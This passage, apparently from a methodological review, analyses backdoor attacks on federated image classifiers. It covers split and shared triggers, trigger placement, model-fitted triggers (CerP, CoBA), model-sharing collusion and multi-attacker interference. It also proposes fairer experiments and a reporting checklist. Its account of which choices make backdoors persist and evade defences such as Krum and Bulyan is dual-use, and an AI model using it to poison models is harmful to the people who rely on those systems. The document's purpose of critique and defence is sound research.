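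With more passes, the gap closed. At four passes, C was 11.2 points behind on MNIST and 0.3 ahead on Fashion-MNIST, and at six it was slightly ahead on both. After 100 benign rounds, C's lead at six passes was 8.7 points on MNIST and 4.9 on Fashion-MNIST, although on MNIST it ranged from −21.9 to +21.3 points across seeds.

The amount of trigger on each image also contributes to the gap between B and C. On Fashion-MNIST with two passes, C trailed B by 53.8 points but trailed the pixel-matched B-q4 by 30.2. Matching the total number of pixels therefore removes nearly half of the gap.

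Lian and colleagues tried longer training for both arms only on these two CNNs. Everywhere else, C used the setting they had picked for B. This probably hurt C little on CIFAR-10, where that setting was already the maximum of six passes. But nobody has searched for the best setting of each arm in every experiment.

### Where the pieces lie

The composition effect changed sign when Lian and colleagues moved the four bars from DBA's compact grid to the corners of the image. The table shows the average effect after 100 benign rounds, with the range over the five seeds in brackets.

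| Task and network | Compact grid | Four corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 (−26.2 to +4.3) | +16.6 (+11.1 to +20.4) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 (−22.9 to −10.6) | +10.0 (+6.9 to +14.5) |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 (−18.6 to +8.9) | +18.5 (+12.9 to +24.1) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.3 (−1.8 to −0.6) | +2.6 (+1.2 to +3.5) |

In the first row, the corner layout raised the ASR of the split attack by 28.5 points and that of the complete trigger by only 2.3, so the benefit comes from training on separate pieces that lie far apart. A middle layout on ResNet-18, with the bars eight pixels apart, gave an effect of +3.8.

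The corner layout gave a low ASR in 2020, which Xie and colleagues suspected was because the network could not connect distant pieces. Lian and colleagues also saw the corner split fail on the small CNNs, where it trailed the complete trigger by about 63 points at the end of the attack. They ran those tests with only two passes of local training and did not repeat them with more, so the short training may explain the failure. They also did not re-run the corner layout with DBA's one-off scaled updates, and the two results remain unreconciled.

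It is also unclear why the corners help, because moving the bars changes both their distance from each other and their distance from the edge of the image. A bar in a corner may look the same to the network in training and in testing, whereas in the compact grid the full trigger surrounds each bar with neighbours that its attacker never showed the model. If so, the model would not need to connect the pieces, because each one could push it towards the target label by itself.

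### Single pieces as triggers

Tests of single pieces support the same conclusion. Lian and colleagues tested every model with all 15 combinations of the four pieces. The results answer a question left open in 2020, whether a model learns the assembled trigger as a unit. For each model in which the full trigger reached at least 50% ASR, they divided the ASR of the best single piece by that of the full trigger. The median ratio was 0.86 in arm C, 0.19 in arm B, and 0.62 in arm D, where attackers trained on pairs.

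A single piece of the trigger reached 80% ASR in 19 of the 60 arm C models and in none of the arm B models. Using the full trigger instead of the best single piece raised ASR by only 13.2 points in the typical C model, compared with 76.0 points in the typical B model.

The matched experiment also included a strict test for a trigger that works only as a whole. The full trigger had to reach at least 80% ASR while every smaller combination stayed at or below 20%. No model in any arm passed, including those whose attackers had used only the complete trigger. These experiments therefore don't support the claim that a split attack teaches the model one composite trigger. The attack instead leaves several triggers that each partly work.

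The training objective is a likely reason. A poisoned image in arm C shows one bar and the target label, so the loss stays high until that bar is enough by itself. In arm B, the loss is low once the four bars together produce the label, so training does not push any single bar to be enough by itself. The linear example did not show this difference because it gave each attacker a fixed total to distribute, whereas in real training the attacker continues until its own samples work.

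The ratio of 0.86 comes from the best of four pieces, so a randomly chosen piece would do worse. A ratio can also be high when the full trigger is mediocre. The difference between the arms is still large for every network. It is smallest for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, at 0.89 and 0.88 in C against 0.30 in B. A defence tested only on the full trigger could miss a piece that still works, which matters for repairs as well as for detection.

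### DBA's own schedule, and fourteen attackers

The main experiment uses repeated, unscaled updates, whereas DBA's results on persistence came from one-off, scaled updates. Lian and colleagues therefore re-ran the one-off setting on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with attackers injecting in turn in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. They matched the effective size of DBA's scaling but kept their own learning rates.

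Right after the last injection, every arm was between 90% and 98%. After 100 benign rounds, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger retained 8.5 points more than a single attacker who had injected once, which reproduces the advantage reported in 2020. Four attackers who each used the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than the single attacker, and they beat the split attack in every seed, by 12.8 points on average.

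The lone attacker who injected four times was 6.1 points behind the four attackers with the complete trigger, and therefore about 6.7 points ahead of the split attack. This agrees with the DBA paper's appendix test on CIFAR-10. It also suggests that extra attackers help mostly by adding updates. Extra identities may affect how often an attacker gets selected more than how strong the backdoor is.

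Lian and colleagues also ran a test that Liu and colleagues had left out of their FCBA experiments, in which all 14 clients used the complete trigger. These clients beat a lone attacker by 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 after 100 benign rounds. Giving them FCBA's combinations of trigger pieces instead added another 9.1 points (range 2.9 to 16.3). On Fashion-MNIST, the two gains were 83.4 and 1.9 points. The combinations helped in every seed, but by much less than the extra attackers did. This test used random sampling and unscaled updates, so it does not exactly repeat FCBA's one-off attack.

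### BackFed and random participation

An earlier benchmark, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), had already cast doubt on splitting the trigger. It tested federated backdoors in a common setup because papers on the subject used such different settings. Each attack controlled 10% of the clients, poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each batch, and acted only when the server happened to select one of its clients. Together, the pieces of the split trigger covered as many pixels as the complete trigger. The comparison was close to update-matched, as defined above, because each image in the split attack carried fewer trigger pixels.

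With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the complete trigger had an average ASR of 58.2% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the split trigger 37.8%. The ASR of the complete trigger stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended, while that of the split trigger never reached 50%. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided among clients by writer, the complete trigger averaged 65.2% and the split trigger 0.2%.

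Dao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of synchronised participation. Under random sampling, the pieces of the trigger reach the model at different times, so the researchers argue that the effects of the pieces no longer add up. They report that DBA's ASR and persistence rise again when the attackers participate as they did in 2020.

The forced-participation runs of Lian and colleagues give this explanation some support. On all four convolutional set-ups, the split attack came closer to matching the complete trigger when all the attackers joined every round. With the CNN on Fashion-MNIST, for example, its deficit at the end of the attack shrank from 53.8 to 20.5 points. But forced participation also packed the same number of updates into 20 rounds instead of 200, so timing was not the only thing that changed. Even with every attacker present, the split trigger finished at most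 half a point ahead of the complete one on these networks.

Both studies used random sampling and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so random sampling also can't explain why their results there disagree. Lian and colleagues found almost no difference during the attack, while Dao and colleagues found a 20-point difference. The attackers' training length is a plausible cause. The near-total failure on FEMNIST, with the small network LeNet, looks much like the runs in which the small CNNs never learned a split trigger after two passes. Dao and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying training length.

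The studies agree on the more limited claim that DBA's split gave no general advantage over the complete trigger when the attackers were held equal. In BackFed, the split was considerably weaker.

### How firm the results are

Five seeds are too few for a two-sided sign test to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even if all five favour one side, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, the probability that five fair coin flips all land the same way. Lian and colleagues therefore report ranges and count signs instead of claiming statistical significance. The resource effect is convincing because it is large and appears in every setting. However, the settings share data and clean starting models, so the 30 agreeing results are not independent.

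Choosing the training length on arm B may also have inflated the resource effect, because Lian and colleagues never retuned the lone attacker in arm A. On the CNNs, attackers with single pieces often failed with shorter training but nearly matched arm B with longer training, and a lone attacker might have gained from the same change. The 64.6-point effect on Fashion-MNIST could therefore overstate what extra attackers add to a well-tuned attack. The 35-point effect on CIFAR-10, where everyone used the longest training, seems less likely to be inflated.

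A stronger lone attacker might also narrow the gap. Lian and colleagues tried a lone attacker based on Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in weights that benign training seldom changes, but it did worse than the plain lone attacker. They acknowledge that their version may be weaker than the tuned original.

The 510 runs of the main experiment followed a plan fixed in advance. The researchers did the other 365 after they knew the main results, and label them exploratory. These include the runs with the corner layout, longer training and 14 attackers, and the re-run of DBA's schedule. So the best evidence in favour of splitting and the best explanation of the 2020 result both come from exploratory runs. The corner result recurred on two networks and two further sets of images, which makes a fluke less likely, but no other group has repeated it.

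All the experiments used small pixel patches in image classification, and the undefended runs used plain averaging. Lian and colleagues did not test natural features such as sunglasses, triggers in text or graphs, or triggers that attackers optimise during training.

### The comparison with independent triggers

Arm B uses a shared trigger and arm C uses a split one. In both arms, the attackers agree on a single pattern in advance, so the experiment cannot show what four attackers gain by sharing a trigger instead of each choosing a complete one independently.

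None of the nineteen studies makes that comparison, and the closest experiments elsewhere all lack part of it. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), each attacker has its own complete trigger but also its own target label, so the attackers compete as well as work separately. Each client in *Act in Collusion* also has its own complete trigger and target label, but the clients follow one plan. Li and colleagues and Datta and colleagues worked with pooled data.

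*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) came closer. Its malicious clients each optimise a trigger without sharing it, and testers then average the triggers into one. The averaged trigger and each of four attackers' own triggers reached an ASR of about 96% to 99%, which shows that several separately computed triggers can work in the same model. But the attackers follow a common method, and Fang and Chen did not include a group that shared one trigger from the start. Such a group could hardly have scored higher anyway, because every ASR was already close to the maximum.

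The missing arm, here called E, would keep arm B's four clients, data, sampling sequence and target label. Each attacker would receive a complete trigger drawn at random from a pool of equal-sized patterns. The experimenters would leave any accidental overlap in place, since attackers who don't know each other could not remove it. Because all the triggers are complete, E can match B in updates, samples, weight and pixels at the same time, which is impossible with a split trigger. Some patterns are easier to learn than others, so the experimenters should run B once with each of the four triggers and compare E with the average.

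E needs at least two scores. The ASR per trigger is the ordinary ASR, measured separately for each attacker's trigger. The ASR for any trigger is the share of images from other classes on which at least one of the four triggers works when the testers try them one at a time. The two are related by

highest single ASR ≤ ASR for any trigger ≤ sum of the four ASRs (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

A defender needs both, because an image is at risk if any of the triggers works on it.

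The existing results suggest how far apart these scores could be. If the other three attackers neither helped nor hindered, each trigger in E would do about as well as the lone attacker's in A, which reached 51.5% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The shared trigger reached 87.0%, so sharing a trigger would raise each attacker's ASR by about 35 points. But if the four triggers also succeeded or failed independently on each image, the ASR for any trigger, which counts an image when at least one trigger works, would be 1 − 0.485⁴, or about 94.5%, and the independent attackers would appear to do better.

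Real successes would probably cluster on the same easily fooled images, which would lower that figure. Four attempts also give a clean model four chances to produce the target label by mistake, so its score on the same measure has to serve as the baseline. Comparing E and A would also show whether attackers who don't know each other but share a target label help or hinder each other.

### A checklist for fair comparisons

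Lian and colleagues use their findings to list what attack and defence papers should report. Most of the list also applies to independent triggers, with the ASR for each trigger and for any trigger replacing the scores for pieces of a split trigger.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers, and how many took part in each round | A stated share of malicious clients does not show how many updates reached the model. |
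| Updates, poisoned samples, total weight and trigger pixels, and which of them match | The same two attacks can rank differently under update matching and pixel matching. |
| A complete-trigger attack with the same attackers and the same layout | Without it, the effect of extra attackers passes for an effect of splitting. |
| Position of the pieces and length of the attackers' local training | Either one can change the sign or the size of the composition effect. |
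| ASR for single pieces and for combinations of pieces | A high score for the full trigger does not show that the model needs all of it. |
| ASR after a stated number of benign rounds | Success while poisoning continues is not persistence. |
| Clean accuracy at each of those times | A backdoor in a model that no longer does its ordinary task is of little use to an attacker. |
| Strong lone attackers as a further baseline, with results for each seed | A weak baseline flatters any group, and an average can hide runs that either worked or failed outright. |
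| Share of malicious updates that a defence let through | A low ASR may mean that the defence blocked the updates or that the attack never worked. |
| ASR for pieces and combinations after a defence or repair | A single piece might still work after the full trigger has stopped working. |

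## Attackers who optimise one trigger together

Most of the attacks described so far use a trigger that the attackers fixed in advance, such as four white bars. The model doesn't initially associate the bars with the target label, so the attackers have to create the whole association through training. But every client in federated learning receives the current model at the start of a round, and an attacker can use it to search for a pattern that already pushes the model's predictions towards the target label. Researchers call this a model-dependent trigger. Several papers combine model-dependent triggers or shared models with collusion and report very high ASRs. The gain could come from fitting the trigger to the model, from sharing models or from the number of attackers.

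### Fitting a pattern to the model

Attackers start from some pattern δ₀ and adjust it until the model's loss on the target label is as low as possible. For colluding attackers who want one common trigger δ, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, write the problem in essentially this form:

minimise over δ: Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(hᵢ(xᵢⱼ + δ), t), subject to ‖δ − δ₀‖ ≤ φ

Here hᵢ is attacker i's copy of the model, xᵢⱼ is the j-th image that this attacker poisons, and t is the target label. The loss ℓ is low when the model predicts t with high confidence, and the limit φ keeps the trigger close to the starting pattern. A variant picks a neuron strongly linked to the target label and searches for the pattern that activates it most.

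Only the outer sum, over the attackers, requires coordination. An attacker working alone minimises its own inner sum to get its own trigger δᵢ. In the linear example from the first section, the pattern that raises the target's score most depends only on the model's weights, so attackers who received the same model would find the same pattern without communicating. In a deep network the best pattern also depends on the images, so attackers with different data would find different triggers, though probably more similar ones than if each had drawn pixels at random. If they also start from the same δ₀, no two of their triggers can be more than 2φ apart. Attackers who fit their triggers separately could therefore end up with nearly the same one.

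Fitting also complicates the measurement of ASR. A pattern that fits the model well enough can change the answers of an unpoisoned model, which makes it an adversarial example instead of a backdoor. In their theory, Lyu and colleagues discuss the extreme case, where the clean model already gives the target label and the attackers need not change it. They consider this hard to achieve in practice, but their results tables do not give the fitted trigger's ASR on a clean model, so some of the reported success could come from the pattern alone.

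### Fitted pieces

In *Coordinated Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning with Model-Dependent Triggers*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2022) combined a split trigger with fitting to the model. According to *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, they train a patch for each compromised client using global models that are close to convergence. Waiting until then makes sense because a pattern fitted to an early model may no longer suit the model a few dozen rounds later. Lian and colleagues add that the fitted triggers make the attackers' updates reinforce each other.

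According to the survey *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), a model-dependent trigger helps to excite the target label, so the attacker's local model is more likely to learn the trigger before the server averages the updates. This expected benefit of fitting the trigger to the model applies equally to a lone attacker. The reinforcement between updates might come from coordination, or from every attacker fitting its patch to nearly the same model.

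An experiment could measure the effect of fitting by having the same clients use fitted patches and random patches of the same size. Measuring the effect of coordination would require a comparison with patches that each client fitted without any information from the others.

### CerP: a common trigger fitted during training

Lyu and colleagues call their attack Cerberus Poisoning, or CerP. In every round of the attack, the colluding clients fit one common trigger to the current model, using all their poisoned images, and then train on it. They also exchange their poisoned models and shape their updates to be harder to detect.

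The experiments used CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST and the Lending Club loan data. Each round had twenty clients, including at most four attackers on the image tasks and three on the loan data. Lyu and colleagues compared CerP with DBA, a "Sybil" attack in which the malicious clients all train on the same fixed trigger, and LIE, which limits how far the malicious updates stray from benign ones. LIE failed under most defences on CIFAR-100.

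The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-100 under five of the defences. Earlier sections described four of them. The fifth, trimmed mean, discards the most extreme values of each weight before averaging.

| Defence | Fixed shared trigger (Sybil) | Split trigger (DBA) | Fitted shared trigger (CerP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 88.1 | 88.2 | 99.3 |
| Bulyan | 87.5 | 5.6 | 99.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 56.7 | 3.9 | 90.2 |
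| RFA | 73.4 | 11.6 | 81.8 |
| FoolsGold | 72.7 | 0.4 | 91.5 |

CerP beat the fixed shared trigger in all 14 defence settings that Lyu and colleagues tested, by between 1.7 and 33.5 points. They state a single limit on the number of attackers for the whole study, so extra attackers probably don't explain the lead. Sharing doesn't explain it either, since both groups share a complete trigger. The remaining possible explanations are CerP's fitted trigger and its shaped updates.

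The middle column is relevant to the earlier dispute about splitting. If the attackers were equal in number, the table compares a split trigger with a complete one, although Lyu and colleagues did not present it that way. The complete trigger did better in 11 of the 14 settings, and the split trigger led by less than two points in the other three. Lian and colleagues, who took their data on this line of work from the later journal version, list no such comparison.

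### What the ablation of CerP separates

Lyu and colleagues also ran CerP with the original trigger instead of the fitted one, changing nothing else. The results are clearest on the loan data, where the Sybil attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of almost 100% in six of the 14 defence settings and 0% in the other eight, while CerP exceeded 99.9% in all 14. Without fitting, CerP also fell to 0% in those eight settings. When they kept the fitting and removed either part of the update shaping, ASR stayed above 99.9%. The fitted trigger therefore accounts for the whole gain on this task.

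On Fashion-MNIST, CerP without fitting reached 70.4% under Multi-Krum and 73.0% under Bulyan. The two versions that kept the fitting but lost part of the update shaping reached about 91% and 85%. Under Krum, however, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, the fitting and the update shaping both mattered. Removing the fitting gave 64.7%, and removing one part of the update shaping gave 62.5%.

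Lyu and colleagues attribute the benefit to smaller updates. If a trigger already moves the model some way towards the target, the attackers have to change the weights less, so a defence that looks for unusual updates is less likely to detect them. The loan results fit this explanation, since the fixed trigger worked almost perfectly wherever a defence let it through. But because ASR was already near its maximum in those cases, the loan data cannot show whether fitting the trigger also makes a backdoor stronger once the updates are accepted. None of the tables includes plain averaging, which would have tested this directly.

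The attackers share a trigger in every version of CerP, so the ablation doesn't separate the effect of fitting a trigger from the effect of fitting it jointly. In the published algorithm, each attacker starts the round from the server's model and fits the trigger before its own training begins. The copies hᵢ in the formula are therefore identical, and joint fitting adds only the other attackers' images. Fitting alone might give almost the same trigger if the attackers have similar data, but pooling the images could matter much more if each attacker holds only a few classes.

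### CoBA and persistence

The journal version, CoBA (2025), extends the tests to CIFAR-10, MNIST and 15 defences. According to Lian and colleagues' summary, the attackers control 20% of the clients by default, or 20 of the 100 clients on the image tasks, and the server draws ten clients at random each round. That gives two attackers per round on average, but in about 36% of rounds the server would draw one or none, so no two attackers could coordinate unless those not drawn also contributed.

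In the persistence test, CoBA's ASR stayed above 60% for 100 rounds after the attack stopped. In the 2026 experiments, 14 attackers shared a fixed trigger, and their lead over a lone attacker implies that their ASR on CIFAR-10 was still at least 58% after 100 benign rounds. The training conditions differ, but a large group of attackers can evidently make a backdoor persist without fitting the trigger, so CoBA's result does not by itself show that a fitted trigger lasts longer.

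In a fair test, CoBA's attackers would use its original trigger instead of the optimised one, with their number, timing and training unchanged. This would measure how much optimising the trigger adds to persistence. In a second run, each attacker would optimise a trigger alone, which would measure how much sharing a trigger adds.

### Sharing a model instead of a trigger

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) introduces CollaPois, an attack in which a group of clients share a trigger pattern and also steer training towards one model that already contains the backdoor. Benign clients with very different data pull the shared model in scattered directions, and the attackers exploit this by all pulling in the same direction.

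Lian and colleagues report testing with 3,400 clients for FEMNIST and 5,600 for Sentiment140, a collection of short messages labelled by sentiment. About 1% of clients take part in each round, and the attackers control 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the total. On FEMNIST that is roughly 3, 17 or 34 attackers. Even with 34, the server would select two or more in only about one round in 22. The benefit of a shared model must therefore come mostly from attackers who act in different rounds but push the global model towards the same result.

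Sharing a backdoored model to steer towards could matter more than sharing a trigger pattern. Two networks can respond to the same trigger and still have very different weights. Averaging works badly for networks that started from different random weights, so attackers steering towards two unrelated backdoored models might interfere with each other. A useful control would keep the same attackers and trigger but have each attacker steer towards a backdoored model it had trained alone. A further run with separate triggers would then show the effect of agreeing on the pattern. Because the paper examines which clients the backdoor affects, it averages success over clients, and its ASR is not directly comparable with the figures above.

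In *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attackers also share model parameters, but in federated self-supervised learning on unlabelled images. Five of 25 clients are malicious, and the server draws ten clients per round for 25 rounds. The attackers split a trigger as in DBA and try different positions, sizes and spacings, but they do not fit its pixels to the model. After each round they combine their models, weighting them by how they relate to each other, and start the next round from the combined model instead of the server's. This is meant to stop benign updates from diluting the backdoor.

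Wang and colleagues tested six pairs of training and test datasets. By their figures, the average ASR across these pairs was 93.4% for ADCA and 61.4% for DBA. UBA, an earlier attack whose members also average their models, reached 66.1%, and BadEncoder, which uses one complete trigger, reached 65.3%. Exchanging models therefore does not guarantee a large gain. Wang and colleagues report that ADCA beat DBA by 40.23 points on the pair CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but they used DBA's score from a different pair, and the correct difference is 32.8 points. They also claim that distributed triggers outperform centralised ones such as BadEncoder's, although DBA scored below BadEncoder on all six pairs.

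The ablation bears more directly on sharing. The full attack reached 96.34%. In the paper's table, the split trigger without the model exchange reached 69.58%, and the exchange without the split trigger reached 87.16%, but the text swaps these two figures. The table is more plausible, because a split trigger without the exchange is close to DBA, which scored between 56% and 65% in the main tests. If the table is right, the exchange added about 27 points and the split about 9.

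Even then, the 27-point gain combines the effects of two changes. The attackers learn from one another, and they no longer start each round from the diluted global model. A client could make the second change without colluding, by continuing from its own previous model. Testing five attackers who each did this, without exchanging anything, would show how much of the gain requires collusion.

ADCA also adds to the conflicting evidence on layout. Placing the pieces in the four corners lowered its ASR sharply, as in the DBA tests of 2020 but unlike the CIFAR-10 results of 2026. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation as Xie and colleagues, but they did not test a complete trigger in the same positions, a comparison that would show whether splitting the trigger causes the loss.

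### A3FL and IBA

Two attacks from 2023 show what a single attacker can do with a fitted trigger. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), fixed triggers often fail because the model keeps changing after the attacker has chosen a pattern, and A3FL, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, adapts its trigger to stay effective. IBA, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, aims for a backdoor that later training cannot easily remove. Lian and colleagues treat both as single-client attacks that a coordinated attack should outperform. They found that none of the nineteen coordinated attacks in their audit had been compared with IBA under a matched schedule.

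Both papers nevertheless include tests with several attackers. In their runs of DBA as a baseline, the A3FL paper used between one and 20 malicious clients out of 100, drawn at random, and the IBA paper used four that took part together every ten rounds. Lian and colleagues recorded these counts only for DBA and did not record whether attackers using A3FL or IBA shared a trigger, so the counts don't show whether either paper tested sharing. In an A3FL run with 20 attackers, all of them could have used one adapted trigger or each could have adapted their own, and only a run with a single attacker avoids this ambiguity.

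### The same attackers, each optimising alone

An experiment with four groups would separate the effect of fitting a trigger from the effect of sharing one. Each group would have the same clients, target label and number of updates, with budgets matched as in the 2026 experiment.

| | Fixed trigger | Fitted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger for all attackers | The shared trigger of arm B | A common trigger fitted together, as in CerP |
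| One trigger per attacker | The proposed arm E | Each attacker fits its own trigger |

The difference between the columns gives the effect of fitting, and the difference between the rows gives the effect of sharing. If sharing helped much less in the right-hand column, fitting would substitute for coordination, since attackers who received the same model would arrive at similar triggers anyway. Experimenters could check for this similarity by measuring how much the separate triggers overlap and testing whether one attacker's trigger activates another's backdoor.

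The attackers in the bottom row must draw their starting patterns independently, because a common δ₀ would already be a form of agreement. In a fifth group, one attacker could fit a trigger on its own data and send it to the others. If that worked as well as fitting the trigger together, the attackers would gain from using the same pattern but not from pooling their images. Every fitted trigger also needs to be tested on a clean model.

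Fang and Chen's 2023 experiment comes close to the bottom right cell, but its ASRs were too near the maximum to show what optimising a trigger together might add in a harder setting. The attackers in *Infighting in the Dark* also optimise their triggers without colluding, but they want different target labels, so a comparison with CerP couldn't separate the effect of not sharing a trigger from the effect of competition between attackers.

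## Independent attackers who poison the same pooled dataset

Researchers have studied independent triggers mostly on pooled data, and the two main studies conflict. Datta and colleagues concluded that attackers ruin one another's backdoors, an effect they called backfiring. Li and colleagues found that most triggers coexist. If backfiring is real, attackers gain a lot by coordinating, and defenders are safer with several attackers than with one.

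### One pool, one to five attackers

Datta and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The defender, who trains the model, supplies 40% of the pool, and the attackers supply the other 60% in equal parts. Each attacker generates a pattern of randomly coloured pixels, adds it to some of its images and relabels those images. In the first experiment, all attackers have the same target label, "2" on MNIST and "bird" on CIFAR-10.

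The poison rate controls the share of an attacker's images that carry the trigger, the size of the region the trigger occupies, and how much of that region it fills. At a rate of 0.2, an attacker marks a fifth of its images, and the trigger replaces at most 4% of the pixels in each. At 0.9, the attacker marks nearly all its images, and the trigger replaces most of each marked image. The table gives each attacker's attack success rate (ASR).

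| Attackers and poison rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.2 | 95.3 | 85.0 |
| Two at 0.2 | 55.0, 51.1 | 45.3, 49.4 |
| Three at 0.2 | 24.4, 25.0, 31.6 | 21.6, 26.7, 38.3 |
| Four at 0.2 | 11.6, 13.3, 5.0, 9.1 | 14.1, 13.3, 13.3, 11.6 |
| Five at 0.2 | 13.3, 13.3, 11.6, 13.3, 5.0 | 10.0, 3.3, 16.7, 18.3, 15.0 |
| Five, the first at 0.4 | 98.3, 10.0, 3.3, 25.0, 8.3 | 53.3, 9.2, 2.5, 1.6, 1.3 |
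| Five at 0.9 | 2.7, 3.0, 2.5, 2.7, 3.1 | 7.2, 8.0, 8.3, 7.8, 6.7 |

ASR roughly halves with the second attacker and again with the third, then levels off at around 10%, although Datta and colleagues describe the decline as linear. When one of five attackers doubles its poison rate, its ASR on MNIST rises to 98.3%. Two of the other four also do better than before, although the researchers write that the change weakens the others. When all five raise their rate to 0.9, every attacker's ASR on MNIST falls to about 3%, an outcome the researchers compare to mutually assured destruction.

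The small differences between attackers probably mean nothing. Allowing for rounding, all ten figures for five attackers at 0.2 are multiples of one sixtieth, as they would be if each test used 60 images. In that case, the gap between 5.0% and 13.3% is only five images.

### Each attacker's share shrinks as attackers join

Because the attackers together always supply 60% of the pool, each newcomer reduces what the others contribute. With N attackers and a poison rate of p, the share of the pool that carries any one attacker's trigger is

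0.6 × p / N

At p = 0.2, a lone attacker marks 12% of the pool, two attackers mark 6% each, and five mark 2.4% each. In the comparisons that followed the 2020 paper, extra attackers brought extra resources. Here the attackers split a fixed total, so the fall in ASR could come from competition between them, smaller shares, or both.

An experiment would separate the effect of the other attackers from that of a smaller share if each attacker poisoned 2.4% of the pool, whether alone or with four others. If a lone attacker with 2.4% still reached about 95% on MNIST, the other attackers would have caused the fall to 11%. If it reached only about 11%, the smaller share would explain the whole fall. The simplest version would take the existing pool for five attackers, undo four attackers' changes to the images and labels, and retrain the model.

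Datta and colleagues tested every trigger alone, and each worked, with an ASR of 82.2% to 95.3% on MNIST and 85.0% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10. But the first attacker's score in these tests is identical to its score in the top row of the table, so the lone attackers apparently had the full 60% of the pool. The tests therefore show that a model can learn each trigger when it marks 12% of the pool, but not whether 2.4% is enough.

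The attacker who raised its rate to 0.4 marked 4.8% of the pool, using a trigger with four to eight times as many pixels, depending on how one reads the description of the region. It reached 98.3% on MNIST with all four rivals still present, so rivals with the same target label evidently do not stop an attacker whose trigger is strong enough. On CIFAR-10, however, the same change brought it only to 53.3%, compared with 85.0% when it attacked alone.

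The bottom row seems to contradict this. At a rate of 0.9, each attacker marks 10.8% of the pool, almost as much as the lone attacker in the top row, yet fails. But at that rate, more than half of the pool consists of images mostly covered in random pixels and labelled "2". It is hard to see how a model trained on that pool could label only 3% of such images "2".

### The same label or different labels

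In a second experiment, at a poison rate of 0.2, Datta and colleagues first gave all the attackers the same target label and then gave each its own. Each attacker's share of the pool was the same in both cases, so the budget problem does not affect this comparison.

| Task and attackers | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two | 45.0, 53.3 | 26.7, 33.3 |
| MNIST, four | 22.5, 21.7, 25.0, 23.3 | 14.2, 26.7, 11.7, 21.6 |
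| CIFAR-10, two | 48.3, 56.7 | 32.6, 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, four | 53.3, 46.7, 45.0, 48.9 | 15.5, 14.8, 24.5, 24.0 |

Eleven of the twelve attackers did better with a common target label than with different ones. This does not fit the paper's explanation that attackers with the same target dilute one another because each adds new features to that class, which weakens the effect of each trigger. If dilution within a class were the main cause, different labels should have helped. Datta and colleagues remark only that attackers with different labels still do worse than they would alone.

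The two experiments also gave different results for the same setup. Four attackers on CIFAR-10 with one label and a poison rate of 0.2 scored between 11.6% and 14.1% in the first experiment and between 45.0% and 53.3% in the second. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than most of the effects it reports. The random patterns may vary a lot in how easy they are to learn.

### Cooperation in the follow-up of 2022

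Datta and Shadbolt (2022) asked in the follow-up, *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, whether attackers could escape backfiring by cooperating. The poison rate is now only the share of an attacker's images that carry the trigger, and the share of each image that the trigger replaces is a separate quantity, the density. The defender supplies 10% of the pool and the attackers divide the other 90%.

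The main comparison still changes each attacker's budget along with the number of attackers. On CIFAR-10, a lone attacker reached an ASR of 89.8% and a hundred attackers averaged 12.1%, but each of the hundred had a hundredth of the lone attacker's budget. That average is also close to what a failed attack would score. On MNIST, the lone attacker's ASR was 100.0%, while the model gave the correct label to 10.4% of the same images. Both figures can be true only if the test set included images of the target class, which make up about a tenth of the total.

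Attackers cooperated by agreeing on a target label, generating triggers that overlapped as little as possible, or both. Datta and Shadbolt did not test a shared trigger, because they expected attackers who shared both a trigger and a label to behave like a single attacker. In the main tests of cooperation, five attackers used a poison rate of 0.55, so each attacker's poisoned data made up 9.9% of the pool (0.9 × 0.55 / 5). The paper prints 0.5%, which would be right for a hundred attackers. The table gives the average ASR without a defence.

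| Density | Random triggers, different labels | Random triggers, one label | Non-overlapping triggers, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 14.6 | 38.2 | 11.3 |
| 0.55 | 6.6 | 93.7 | 14.8 |
| 0.95 | 31.3 | 98.4 | 12.4 |

At a density of 0.55, agreeing on a label raised the average by 87 points without changing anyone's share of the pool. A hundred attackers averaged 99.8% when they all used one label and 20.4% when they were spread over five. Partial agreement did little for five attackers. When two of them chose the same label at a density of 0.55, those two reached only 16.4% and 8.3%. The abstract of *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* nevertheless reports a "consistent backfiring phenomenon" across a wide range of games.

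These results also contradict the collapse reported in 2021, when five attackers with one label, dense triggers and 10.8% of the pool each scored about 7% to 8% on CIFAR-10. In 2022, five attackers with one label, dense triggers and 9.9% of the pool each scored between 91.8% and 100%.

### What the model may have learned

Datta and Shadbolt suggest that attackers who share a target label succeed because their triggers overlap, which lets the model learn the part they have in common. Random triggers overlap by chance. If two patterns each cover a share d of the pixels, their overlap covers about d² of the image, and the cosine similarity of their shapes is about d²/d = d. This measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical shapes. The reported similarities for the three densities, about 0.15, 0.55 and 0.95, match this estimate. The attackers' colours differ, so the patterns are less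 alike than their shapes.

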